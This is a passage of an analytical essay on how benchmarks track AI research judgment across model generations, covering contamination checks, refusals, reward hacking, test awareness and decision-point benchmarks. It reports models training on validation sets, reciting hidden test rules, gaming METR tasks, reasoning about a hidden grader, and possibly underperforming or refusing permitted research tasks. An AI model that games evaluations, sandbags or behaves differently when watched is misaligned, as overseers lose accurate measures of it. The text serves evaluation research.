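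A leaked direction therefore helps an agent less if the agent can't carry it out. If newer models execute better, the same leak will raise their scores more than their predecessors' scores, even if all of them had seen it. TasteVal removes most of this difference by giving every model the same Coder, but this also means that even a model that codes badly could benefit from a leak.

### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

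One way to look for exposure is to compare a model's results on papers published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives agents the research question of a published paper and scores how much of the paper's finding they rediscover. It compares scores on older and newer papers separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. Scores were higher on the older papers in three of six comparisons and on the newer papers in the other three.

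This is weak evidence that exposure made no difference, because the groups were tiny. GPT-5 scored 44.5 on seven older papers of medium difficulty and 23.1 on six newer ones. That gap could come from memory, chance or the choice of papers. The authors also warn that cutoff dates are approximate and that nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check in *IdeaTaste*. Their agents search the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and write research proposals. The benchmark compares the proposals with about 11,600 papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. For idea matching, a language model breaks each paper and proposal into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The score is the percentage of the papers' parts that also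 appear in a closely related proposal, with more weight on parts that papers rarely share. The papers score only about 12 percent when matched against one another, so low scores are normal.

Two of the six models could not have seen any of the 2026 papers. The training data of Meta's Llama 4 Scout ends in August 2024, and the public web data behind Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ends in February 2025. The other four models came out in 2026 and might have seen some. Those four matched fewer ideas than the two older models, averaging 1.68 percent against 3.10 percent, when they should have matched more if exposure helped.

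The 2026 models did score higher on citation matching, which compares reference lists, 5.06 to 4.14. Zhong and colleagues think greater ability explains this better than exposure, partly because Haiku came close to each of the newer models.

Most of the gap in idea matching comes from Llama 4 Scout. In the setup where agents could read one another's proposals, it averaged 4.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for Haiku and 1.3 to 2.6 percent for the 2026 models. But expert reviewers who didn't know the source of the proposals gave Llama's proposals the lowest overall rating among the six models. Perhaps its proposals were general enough to share a problem or motivation with many papers. The six models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of exposure.

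A second check avoids that problem by using a single model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has a stated data cutoff of March 2026, so it might have seen the papers from January to March but not those from April onward. Zhong and colleagues compared how closely its ideas matched the papers in each group, across 16 combinations of research area and agent setup. Its raw scores were higher on the earlier papers in 13 of the 16, but in three of the four areas those papers also matched one another more closely. Relative to how closely the human-written papers matched one another, its scores were higher on the earlier papers in 9 of the 16 cases, about what chance would produce.

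Both checks are evidence against a large effect of exposure on idea matching. They are weaker evidence about reused benchmarks, because any exposure in IdeaTaste is spread over thousands of recent papers, while a reused benchmark may have only eight tasks, and discussion of them can accumulate for years.

### Changing the tasks and searching the logs

Evaluators can also change the details of an old task and check whether the score drops. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from Moonshot, fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

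In a series, evaluators can allow for this by comparing two generations on both versions:

excess gain = (new model − old model, on original tasks) − (new model − old model, on altered tasks)

Suppose an old model scores 60 percent on the original tasks and 50 percent on the altered ones, and a new model scores 80 and 60 percent. The new model gains 20 points on the original tasks but only 10 on the altered ones. The excess gain of 10 points suggests that the new model benefits from familiarity with the originals. This calculation becomes unreliable when scores are near 100 percent, because a model that already scores 95 percent can gain at most 5 points.

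To test judgment, the alteration has to change which direction is best, since otherwise a remembered choice would still work. If the pool in the nine-language task contained 200 million tokens of Zulu instead of 12 million, there would be no need to repeat any of it. A model that still planned its experiments around scarce Zulu text would show that it was relying on memory of the original task. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar test by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden grading rule after they had edited the task to contradict it.

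Searching the logs can catch a model that mentions something it had no way of knowing. In the same replication, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden test rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 for 6 of 66. The later model shows more signs of exposure, which is the pattern that distorts a series. However, an automatic judge flagged these cases, and some may be good guesses. In one, the model listed the pitch ranges of four singing voices, which are standard and could have come from a music textbook.

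Investigators can also find web lookups in logs if they know what to look for. Wang and colleagues note that a list of suspicious addresses misses answers on forums and exam-preparation sites, and flags dataset pages that don't contain the answer. They had a language model read the retrieved pages instead. On the benchmark where they could check it fully, this method found 83.3 percent of the real leaks and raised no false alarms.

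Finding a leak doesn't show how much it changed the score. When Anthropic improved its log checks for BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, it found 11 questions that Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 right. The overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

Deciding what counts as a leak is harder for research judgment. TasteVal lets both models and human experts read up on the field, so reading a paper on data mixtures is allowed, but reading someone's results on the same task is contamination. A log may contain many pages that fall between the two. It also won't include what a model remembers from training unless the model mentions it.

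### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from public code projects, is the best-documented case of a major agent benchmark losing credibility because of contamination. OpenAI published it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

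OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out anything they remembered. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for this.

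Faulty tests made the contamination more damaging. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a model would have to guess the name unless it had seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a feature from a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks, though it didn't estimate how much exposure raised them.

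### What the defenses cost

The most direct defense is to keep the tasks private. Jaffe and Sherburn do this, and they also require that no solution exists online and that solutions copied from similar problems don't score well. But testing a company's model normally means sending the tasks to the company's servers, so in each round of testing, their privacy depends on how the company handles the data. When METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only hosting services that don't retain the data.

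Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, but nobody outside the TasteVal project can read its tasks. It would help to let a few independent researchers inspect the tasks in confidence and to publish each task once it is retired. The tasks could still become saturated even if they were kept perfectly secret.

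Another defense is to use questions whose answers nobody has published yet. Shadow evaluations do this by taking the question from an unpublished paper, but the protection ends when the paper comes out.

Tasks dated after training are also useful only for a limited time. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses biomedical papers published between July and September 2026, after the latest stated cutoff of any model it tested. It cautions that stated cutoffs don't rule out exposure in later stages of training. Next year's models may well have trained on these papers, so the set gives a fair comparison of current models but can't be used to track later ones. IdeaTaste handles this by collecting a new set of papers each year, so scores from different years come from different tests.

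Replacing tasks regularly breaks a fixed-task series in the same way, and the new tasks may be worse. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation, this time because of task quality rather than contamination.

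Replacing a few tasks at a time would do less damage. If TasteVal replaced two of its eight tasks each year and ran some older models on the new ones, those models' results would link the old scores to the new. Comparing gains on the old and new tasks would also give the excess gain, with the new tasks in place of the altered ones. The old tasks could stay unless newer models improved much more on them than on the new ones, though with only two new tasks the difference would have to be large to stand out from chance. At the average cost of TasteVal's expert runs, new human baselines for two tasks would cost about $55,000, plus around 60 hours of design work.

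## What else changes between generations besides ability?

A newer model can score lower than its predecessor on a research task because it refused part of the work, or higher because it cheated. Neither difference reflects its judgment, but both affect the scores tracked across generations unless the evaluator has a rule for handling refusals and cheating.

### Refusals and developer limits

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn left out an earlier model, Fable 5.0, because it often refused on most of the tasks.

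One possible cause is a limit that Anthropic built into Fable 5.0 (released as Claude Fable 5) when it launched in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), classifiers intervene when they detect requests for "frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic worried that the model would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It expected no effect on the vast majority of AI research, but the limit could still cover much of TasteVal, whose tasks include choosing pretraining data and training language models. The one task that the later models refused may have set off a different safeguard, since the benchmark also includes work with adversarial prompts.

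What happens to a blocked request depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests in Anthropic's apps. Through the API, a blocked request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has turned on the same fallback. One evaluator could therefore record a refusal where another records a score that partly reflects an older model's answers.

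Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners and with some safeguards lifted. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's benchmark chart marks results where fallbacks put Fable 5 slightly below Mythos 5. The gap is much larger in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests because the classifiers kept handing the work to Opus 4.8, so a series based on Fable 5 would have shown almost no progress in cybersecurity.

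The first version of the limit on AI research would have been even harder to handle because users couldn't see it. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. An evaluator would have received a worse experiment plan and would probably have blamed the model's judgment. Anthropic replaced this version with the visible one within days.

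Restrictions can also change while a model keeps its name. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent. Evaluators therefore need to record the model's name, the test date and every refusal message.

### Missing data or failure?

Jaffe and Sherburn count a refusal as missing data. As a check, they rescored every model and the human experts on the seven tasks that nobody refused. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier moved from 2.30 to 2.25 (interval 1.16 to 4.29), and Fable 5.1's moved from 1.72 to 1.68 (interval 0.76 to 3.81).

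So the two models didn't gain much from being compared on a different set of tasks. The check can't show how they would have done on the eighth task, but because TasteVal's overall score is a geometric mean, we can calculate how much a given result would have changed it. If Opus 5.5 had only matched the experts on that task, its compute multiplier would have been 2.30^(7/8), or about 2.07. If it had scored 0.25, the multiplier would have been about 1.74.

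Counting the refusal as a failure makes a much larger difference. TasteVal assigns failed tasks a value of 0.01, which would lower Opus 5.5's performance multiplier to (1.14⁷ × 0.01)^(1/8), or about 0.63. The table also shows the effect of a compute multiplier of 0.01 for the task, a value assumed for illustration. The doubling times use only two models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5.

| Treatment of the refusal | Performance multiplier | Compute multiplier | Doubling time of compute multiplier |
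|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 1.14 | 2.30 | 3.1 months |
| Failure | 0.63 | 1.17 | 4.6 months |

GPT-5.2's performance multiplier was 0.70. One refused task in eight would therefore turn nine months of clear progress into a slight decline, and most of the drop would come from the arbitrary value of 0.01.

Treating a refusal as missing data is better for measuring judgment, because a refusal contains no experiments to evaluate. Counting it as a failure makes more sense for measuring what a paying customer can get done. But excluding refused tasks becomes risky if refusals become more common. Developers have the most reason to restrict the tasks that look most like frontier AI research, so the series would gradually shift toward measuring judgment on tasks that look less like that research.

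Evaluators can avoid some of this by asking for a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic already gives some outside testers versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. These versions are an imperfect substitute because they were trained differently. Anthropic also found that even its own "helpful-only" version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.

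### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a score in a way the task forbids. On TasteVal, the most common form was training on the validation set, which accounted for a third of invalid submissions. In the nine-language task, a model that did this would train on clean text similar to the hidden test text, while other models had only raw web pages.

After each run, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 receives the task and all the transcripts and logs. It has up to 100 turns to decide whether each submission broke the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn check every flagged submission by hand and discard those they confirm broke the rules. If they discard the official submission, the unflagged one with the best validation score replaces it. A run with no unflagged submissions gets the naive score.

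| Runs with reward hacking | Models at their main settings |
|---|---|
| 0% | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.0, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 |
| 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Kimi K3 |
| 4–5% | GPT-5.5, o1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B |
| 6–8% | GLM 5.3, GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4 |
| 10% | Kimi K2.5 |

The human experts had no violations. Most models had 48 runs, so 2 percent is a single run and the order of the models in the table means little. Even a model with no violations in 48 runs could have a true rate of about 6 percent. The four models that scored above the experts had none in about 180 combined runs, which is better evidence that cheating on these tasks has become rare among frontier models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating.

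The correction probably makes the trend slightly steeper, because it removes more illegitimate gains from the older models than from the newest ones. The effect should be small at these rates.

A bigger uncertainty is how much cheating the auditor missed, since checking flagged submissions by hand only removes false alarms. Opus 5.5 also audited its own runs, and it may fail to flag a trick for the same reason it treated the trick as acceptable during the run. Running a second auditor from another company on a sample of the unflagged submissions would be a useful check.

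METR has had more trouble with cheating than Jaffe and Sherburn have. In a June 2025 post, METR described increasingly clear cases in which models tried to get impossibly high scores on its tasks. When it evaluated GPT-5 before release that summer, automated review of the model's reasoning found many more, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

When METR estimates time horizons, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. It's unclear how much this usually changes an estimate, but GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted its cheating.

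Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have passed honestly. Excluding the run assumes that the model's other runs are representative, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly on tasks they find hard. Unlike METR's pass-or-fail tasks, TasteVal can often avoid this choice, because a run contains many submissions and usually at least one is honest and can still be scored. The model still loses the computing time it spent on the forbidden submission, which seems fair.

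Cheating can also affect which models appear in a series. METR publishes an estimate only when it is confident in the result, and it warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. Models are often missing because staff time is limited. But if the models that cheat most are also the hardest to measure, the published trend will overrepresent those that cheat less.

### Awareness of being tested

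A model that suspects it is being tested might work more carefully than usual, avoid risky shortcuts, or deliberately do badly. If newer models notice tests more often, their scores could change for that reason alone.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for signs that the models knew they were being evaluated in 16 runs by Fable 5.1 and 16 by GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code at medium effort, did most of the reading. In about half of its own runs, Fable 5.1 discussed a "grader" or "verifier" other than the task's scoring script. It often wondered what this grader would allow and then chose the stricter interpretation. In one run, it decided against a use of the validation set because "losing the score entirely would be worse than the modest gain". In another, it referred to what "every participant" would run into. They found no statement by GPT-6 Astra suggesting that it knew it was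 being evaluated.

These remarks reveal less than they may seem to, because TasteVal's example task tells the Researcher that it will be scored and that breaking a rule leads to disqualification. A sensible reader would think about who enforces the rules. The effect on behavior matters more. Fable 5.1's caution might have led it to pass up some legitimate improvements, and it might also help explain why the audit found no reward hacking in its runs. If so, the model might follow the rules less strictly in ordinary research, where nobody has mentioned disqualification.

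The review is too small to show how awareness affects the trend. It covered two recent models and no older ones for comparison, and Fable 5.1 was reading its own transcripts. The review could find awareness only when a model put it into words, and Anthropic's measurements of Mythos 5's internal activity show that the model doesn't always do so. Anthropic also found that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

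Deliberate underperformance would be the most serious problem for a series, because it would hide progress. METR judged it unlikely for GPT-5, based on the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had trained and tested the model, but that judgment covers only one model from 2025. For later models, evaluators could run the same task with and without references to scoring and compare the quality of the model's experiments. Repeating this with an older model would show whether the difference is growing.

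### Withdrawn models and new graders

Evaluators need old models long after their release to link new tasks or scaffolds to old scores. Jaffe and Sherburn could still run GPT-4 three years after its release, but continued access isn't guaranteed even for new models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, access returned about three weeks later, on 1 July. An evaluator who had planned to test the models during the suspension would have had a gap in their series of results.

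Smaller interruptions can also affect results. On TasteVal, errors by model providers blocked the Researcher or the Coder for more than 100 minutes in 0.8 percent of runs. Such delays are harmless with a 120-hour limit but would matter on a benchmark that gives models only a few hours.

TasteVal's main vulnerability is its dependence on Opus 4.8, which serves as the Coder, runs both monitors, and answers the Researcher's questions about the Coder's progress. If Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.8, all of these parts would change at once, and new models would no longer work under the same conditions as the human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn would need to run several existing models with both the old and the new Coder while Opus 4.8 was still available.

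Graders also change, and the records of those changes can be wrong. Two weeks after publishing its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the card's description of the BenchCAD benchmark. The card had described a grading change that wasn't yet in place when Anthropic produced the published scores. Anyone who relied on that description to compare those scores with later ones would have adjusted for a change that hadn't happened.

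Human graders can also change between generations, and different graders often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If one panel rejects an old agent's paper and another accepts a new agent's paper, the change of panel alone could explain the different outcomes.

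Stored outputs let an evaluator separate the effect of a new judge from the effect of a new model. Suppose an old judge gave an old model's work 60 points, and a new judge gives a new model's work 75. The evaluator then has the new judge grade the old work, which gets 68. Of the 15-point gain, 8 points came from the change of judge and 7 from the change of model. If the old judge is still available, having it grade the new work would complete the comparison. Both judges could prefer the newer model's writing style, so it also helps to have human experts regrade a sample without knowing which model produced each piece.

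Evaluators can regrade old runs only if they keep enough records. Kirgis and colleagues released the agents' code and logs and the experts' reviews, but for one of their two studies they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the original research was still unpublished. TasteVal deletes each submission after scoring it but keeps the code, settings and notes needed to rebuild it. A better auditor could therefore recheck every old run for cheating, and it should, since applying a stricter audit only to new models would understate their progress. Scoring the old submissions on a new test set would be harder, because someone would have to retrain the models, and retraining can give a slightly different result.

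Regrading a withdrawn model's stored transcripts also can't show which experiments it would have chosen on a new task or with a larger budget. Evaluators should therefore run a model on any replacement tasks they have ready before it is withdrawn, even if they don't plan to use those tasks for another year.

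## Do newer models make better choices at single decision points?

A TasteVal run contains dozens of decisions, and the final score doesn't show which of them a newer model made better. Evaluators can instead pick out one decision and ask every model that is still available what it would do. Each answer takes little compute, but usually nobody carries out the model's choice, so the evaluator needs another way to tell good choices from bad ones.

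Four sets of results came out between June and October 2026, and two of them are true series across model generations. In one, Anthropic asked models for the next step in real research sessions. In the other, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of TasteVal experiments. A benchmark called TASTE also gave every model the same questions, but its 19 models came out within about nine months and nearly all scored close to chance. TASTE-BENCH, a separate work, mostly compares models of about the same age.

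### Earlier tests based on citations

In December 2025, Mahajan and colleagues published *TastyBench*, which treated taste as the ability to predict how quickly a paper would gather citations. They chose 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and ranked them by citations gained per month over 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results, and the tested models then chose between ideas two at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as badly as some weaker open models.

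Mahajan and colleagues doubted their own measure because citations may reflect an author's fame or access to computing power, and because every paper in the set had done well enough to be published. They also had no human baseline, so the task may be too hard for anyone to do well.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach. Ten models rated 300 papers from six fields. Citations count for 29.5 percent of the target score, the journal for 15.3 percent, and the size and international spread of the team for 10.1 percent. Models generally did better when they could query citation databases, but with that access the benchmark tests searching as much as taste. A model may also remember how well a paper from 2023 or earlier was received. A researcher has to judge an idea before any of this information exists.

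### Moments when researchers took a detour

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on the company's own research. Between January and March 2026, its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic identified 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. It showed each model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

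Nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Mythos Preview, were tested on the same 129 decision points. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, made a better choice than the researcher at 51 percent of them. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, did so at 64 percent, or about 17 more decision points.

These percentages can't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because every moment in the set is one when the researcher chose badly. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. If an evaluator keeps only the researcher's bad choices, the model will have the better step in about 80 percent of them, although the two are equally good. A model that chooses well 64 percent of the time would have the better step in about 64 percent of them, although the researcher is better overall.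 Anthropic says the comparison isn't like-for-like and uses the researcher's choice only as a baseline for comparing models.

To check whether the judge favored AI suggestions regardless of quality, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time in these cases, so it doesn't favor a suggestion just because it comes from an AI.

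Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how far the models are from beating the researchers. Suppose every decision is either a detour or a strong move, and a model wins 64 percent of the detours and 20 percent of the strong moves. It would win more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of them were detours (0.68 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.50). Researchers at a leading AI company presumably take detours less often than that.

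For a series, it matters more whether the judge prefers the way newer models write. The check can't be used to tell, because Anthropic gives one approximate figure for the strong moves rather than one per model. If the newer models' win rate had also risen sharply on the strong moves, where there was little to improve, the judge's preferences would be a plausible explanation. The judge also had to guess how most suggestions would have turned out, since it had results only for the directions the researcher had tried.

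The sessions themselves may also have biased the results. The researchers were working with Claude, so a Claude model may have suggested some of the detours. That model would tend to repeat its mistake in the test, while a later model might avoid it. This could have lowered the score of Opus 4.5, which was available throughout the period, and so exaggerated the improvement.

### Research proposals that experts preferred

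*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about problems in the field. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They scored alone first, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

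When two proposals answered the same question, one researcher's initial preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and to 83 percent when the two scores also differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from clear preferences like these, including pairs that answered different questions. They let each proposal appear at most ten times, which left 92 pairs.

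They estimate that experts would score 77 percent on these pairs. To get this figure, they compared each label with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because dropping different pairs to enforce the limit of ten would have given anything from 70 to 82 percent.

The larger Anthropic models scored as follows, where guessing earns 50 percent:

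| Model | Released | Score on TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, and the lowest score was 41 percent. The scores average 52 percent with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the same spread that guessing would produce on 92 pairs. They have almost no correlation with release date.

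Even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60 percent about half the time. Fable 5's improvement from 48 percent at low reasoning effort to 60 percent at maximum effort is better evidence. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, so the same chance effects may have contributed to both improvements.

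The wording of the prompt affects scores about as much as the choice of model. Opus 5 scored 51 percent in the main test, where models were told to predict a particular researcher's preference. When asked for its own judgment instead, it scored 62 percent, ahead of Fable 5's 60 percent in the same setting.

Part of the shortfall arises because the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question, although both they and the researchers had been instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 chose correctly only 31 percent of the time with the question visible and 47 percent with it hidden. On the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, it chose correctly 69 percent of the time with the questions visible, not far below the researchers' 76 percent.

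Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. The models could apparently identify the novelty that researchers valued, but gave it little weight when choosing between proposals.

The expert figure also depends heavily on four proposals, which account for 40 of the 92 pairs, and on one researcher, who supplied about 40 percent of the labels. On the remaining 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62 percent and the researchers about 70 percent, a difference far too small to establish with so few pairs.

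### How large a change could these tests detect?

If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 92 pairs and a score near 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points either way. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 7.4 points. The difference must then be about 14 points to be significant at the 95 percent level.

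If the true difference were exactly 14 points, chance would push the measured difference below that threshold half the time. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a test to detect it 80 percent of the time. The table gives these figures for three test sizes, including TASTE-BENCH's 502 questions.

| Questions | Margin on one score | Smallest significant difference | Difference detected 80% of the time |
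|---|---|---|---|
| 92 (TASTE) | ±10 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| 129 (Anthropic) | ±9 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| 502 (TASTE-BENCH) | ±4 points | 6 points | 9 points |

By this calculation, the rise from 51 to 64 percent on Anthropic's test is just significant, with an interval from about 1 to 25 points. The interval may be narrower in reality because both models faced the same moments. What matters then is how often only one of them beat the researcher:

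SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Here b is the share of moments that only the newer model won, and c is the share that only the older one won. If Mythos Preview won 25 moments that Opus 4.5 lost, and Opus 4.5 won 8 that Mythos Preview lost, the interval would shrink to about 5 to 21 points. Anthropic would have to publish the result for each moment for readers to calculate the actual interval. The interval would be wider if several moments came from the same session or researcher, because those moments aren't independent.

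TASTE is too small to contradict Anthropic's result. If one model were truly 13 points better than another, a comparison on 92 pairs would miss the difference more than half the time. Fitting a line to the scores of all 19 models helps, but the fit is still consistent with a rise or fall of up to about 9 points over the nine months, and the repeated proposals make the real uncertainty larger. To detect a 5-point difference between two models 80 percent of the time, a benchmark like TASTE would need about 1,600 independent pairs.

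### Forks with a recorded outcome

Pan and colleagues relied on the recorded outcomes of agents' runs instead of expert opinions. TASTE-BENCH has 502 questions, including the 112 research questions described earlier and 390 from software-engineering runs. Each question gives a model the task, the work so far and two possible directions.

In one example, an agent had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. The damage had raised the model's loss from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent could retrain the embedding with the rest of the model fixed, or keep rescaling it. Retraining lowered the loss to 7.38, while the best rescaling lowered it to 10.15.

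Each question appears twice, with the two directions in opposite orders, and a model gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 percent on average, and always choosing the first option would score zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7 percent, with research and engineering weighted equally. If each answer is counted separately, which raises the guessing score to 50 percent, it scores 65.2 percent.

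Only one pair of successive flagship models allows a fair comparison between generations. GPT-5.5 scored 59.5 percent, almost the same as its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the research questions, GPT-5.5 got 71 of 112 right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70. The scores of Grok 4.20 Reasoning (15.7 percent) and Grok 4.5 (54.6 percent) aren't fairly comparable, because nearly half of the older model's responses contained no readable answer and counted as wrong.

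The two OpenAI models also helped create the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol selected the forks and wrote the options, which may have made the wording easier for it to interpret. Many of the engineering questions come from mistakes that GPT-5.5 agents made, which could put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage. Both effects would favor GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can't explain why it did no better than GPT-5.5.

The clearest result is about how far ahead a model has to predict. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by when evidence for the better direction becomes visible.

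| Where the deciding evidence lies | Questions | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact in the work so far | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints in the work so far | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The first observation after the choice | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| Later checks or further work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the right answers when it did the sorting, so it may have labeled some facts decisive because they seemed obvious in hindsight. That could exaggerate the decline but probably doesn't account for a drop this large. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to maximum barely changed its accuracy (−0.2 points) and didn't help on the forks that depended on later work.

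These forks may be unpredictable. Two human reviewers chose a direction before reading what had happened, then judged again afterward. Their later answers agreed with the labels in 170 of 172 clear judgments, and Pan and colleagues used only those answers to check the labels. The earlier answers could have provided the human baseline that TASTE-BENCH needs. If experts also did no better than guessing on the most distant forks, a low score there wouldn't mean that a model had poor judgment.

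### Predicting the result of an experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four tasks. For each prediction, they gave the model the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the run with their scores. A researcher who can predict a result accurately can skip that experiment and use the computing time for a more uncertain one.

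Scores on different tasks have different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide each error by the typical change between experiments:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores

Suppose a run has produced losses of 3.60, 3.54 and 3.50, so the average change is 0.05. If the next experiment has a loss of 3.47 and the model predicted 3.49, the model's scaled error is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. Predicting the last loss again, 3.50, would have given 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. Jaffe and Sherburn cap each scaled error at 2 so that a few disastrous experiments don't dominate the average.

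On the real data, predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would have some error, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this minimum error at 0.211 by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds.

The models' best error is about 0.41, halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor of 0.211. Measured from the better of the two naive forecasts, models have closed about 43 percent of the gap to the floor. The true floor is probably higher than 0.211, because the reruns didn't include differences in how the Coder might implement the same description, so models may have closed more of the achievable gap than these figures suggest.

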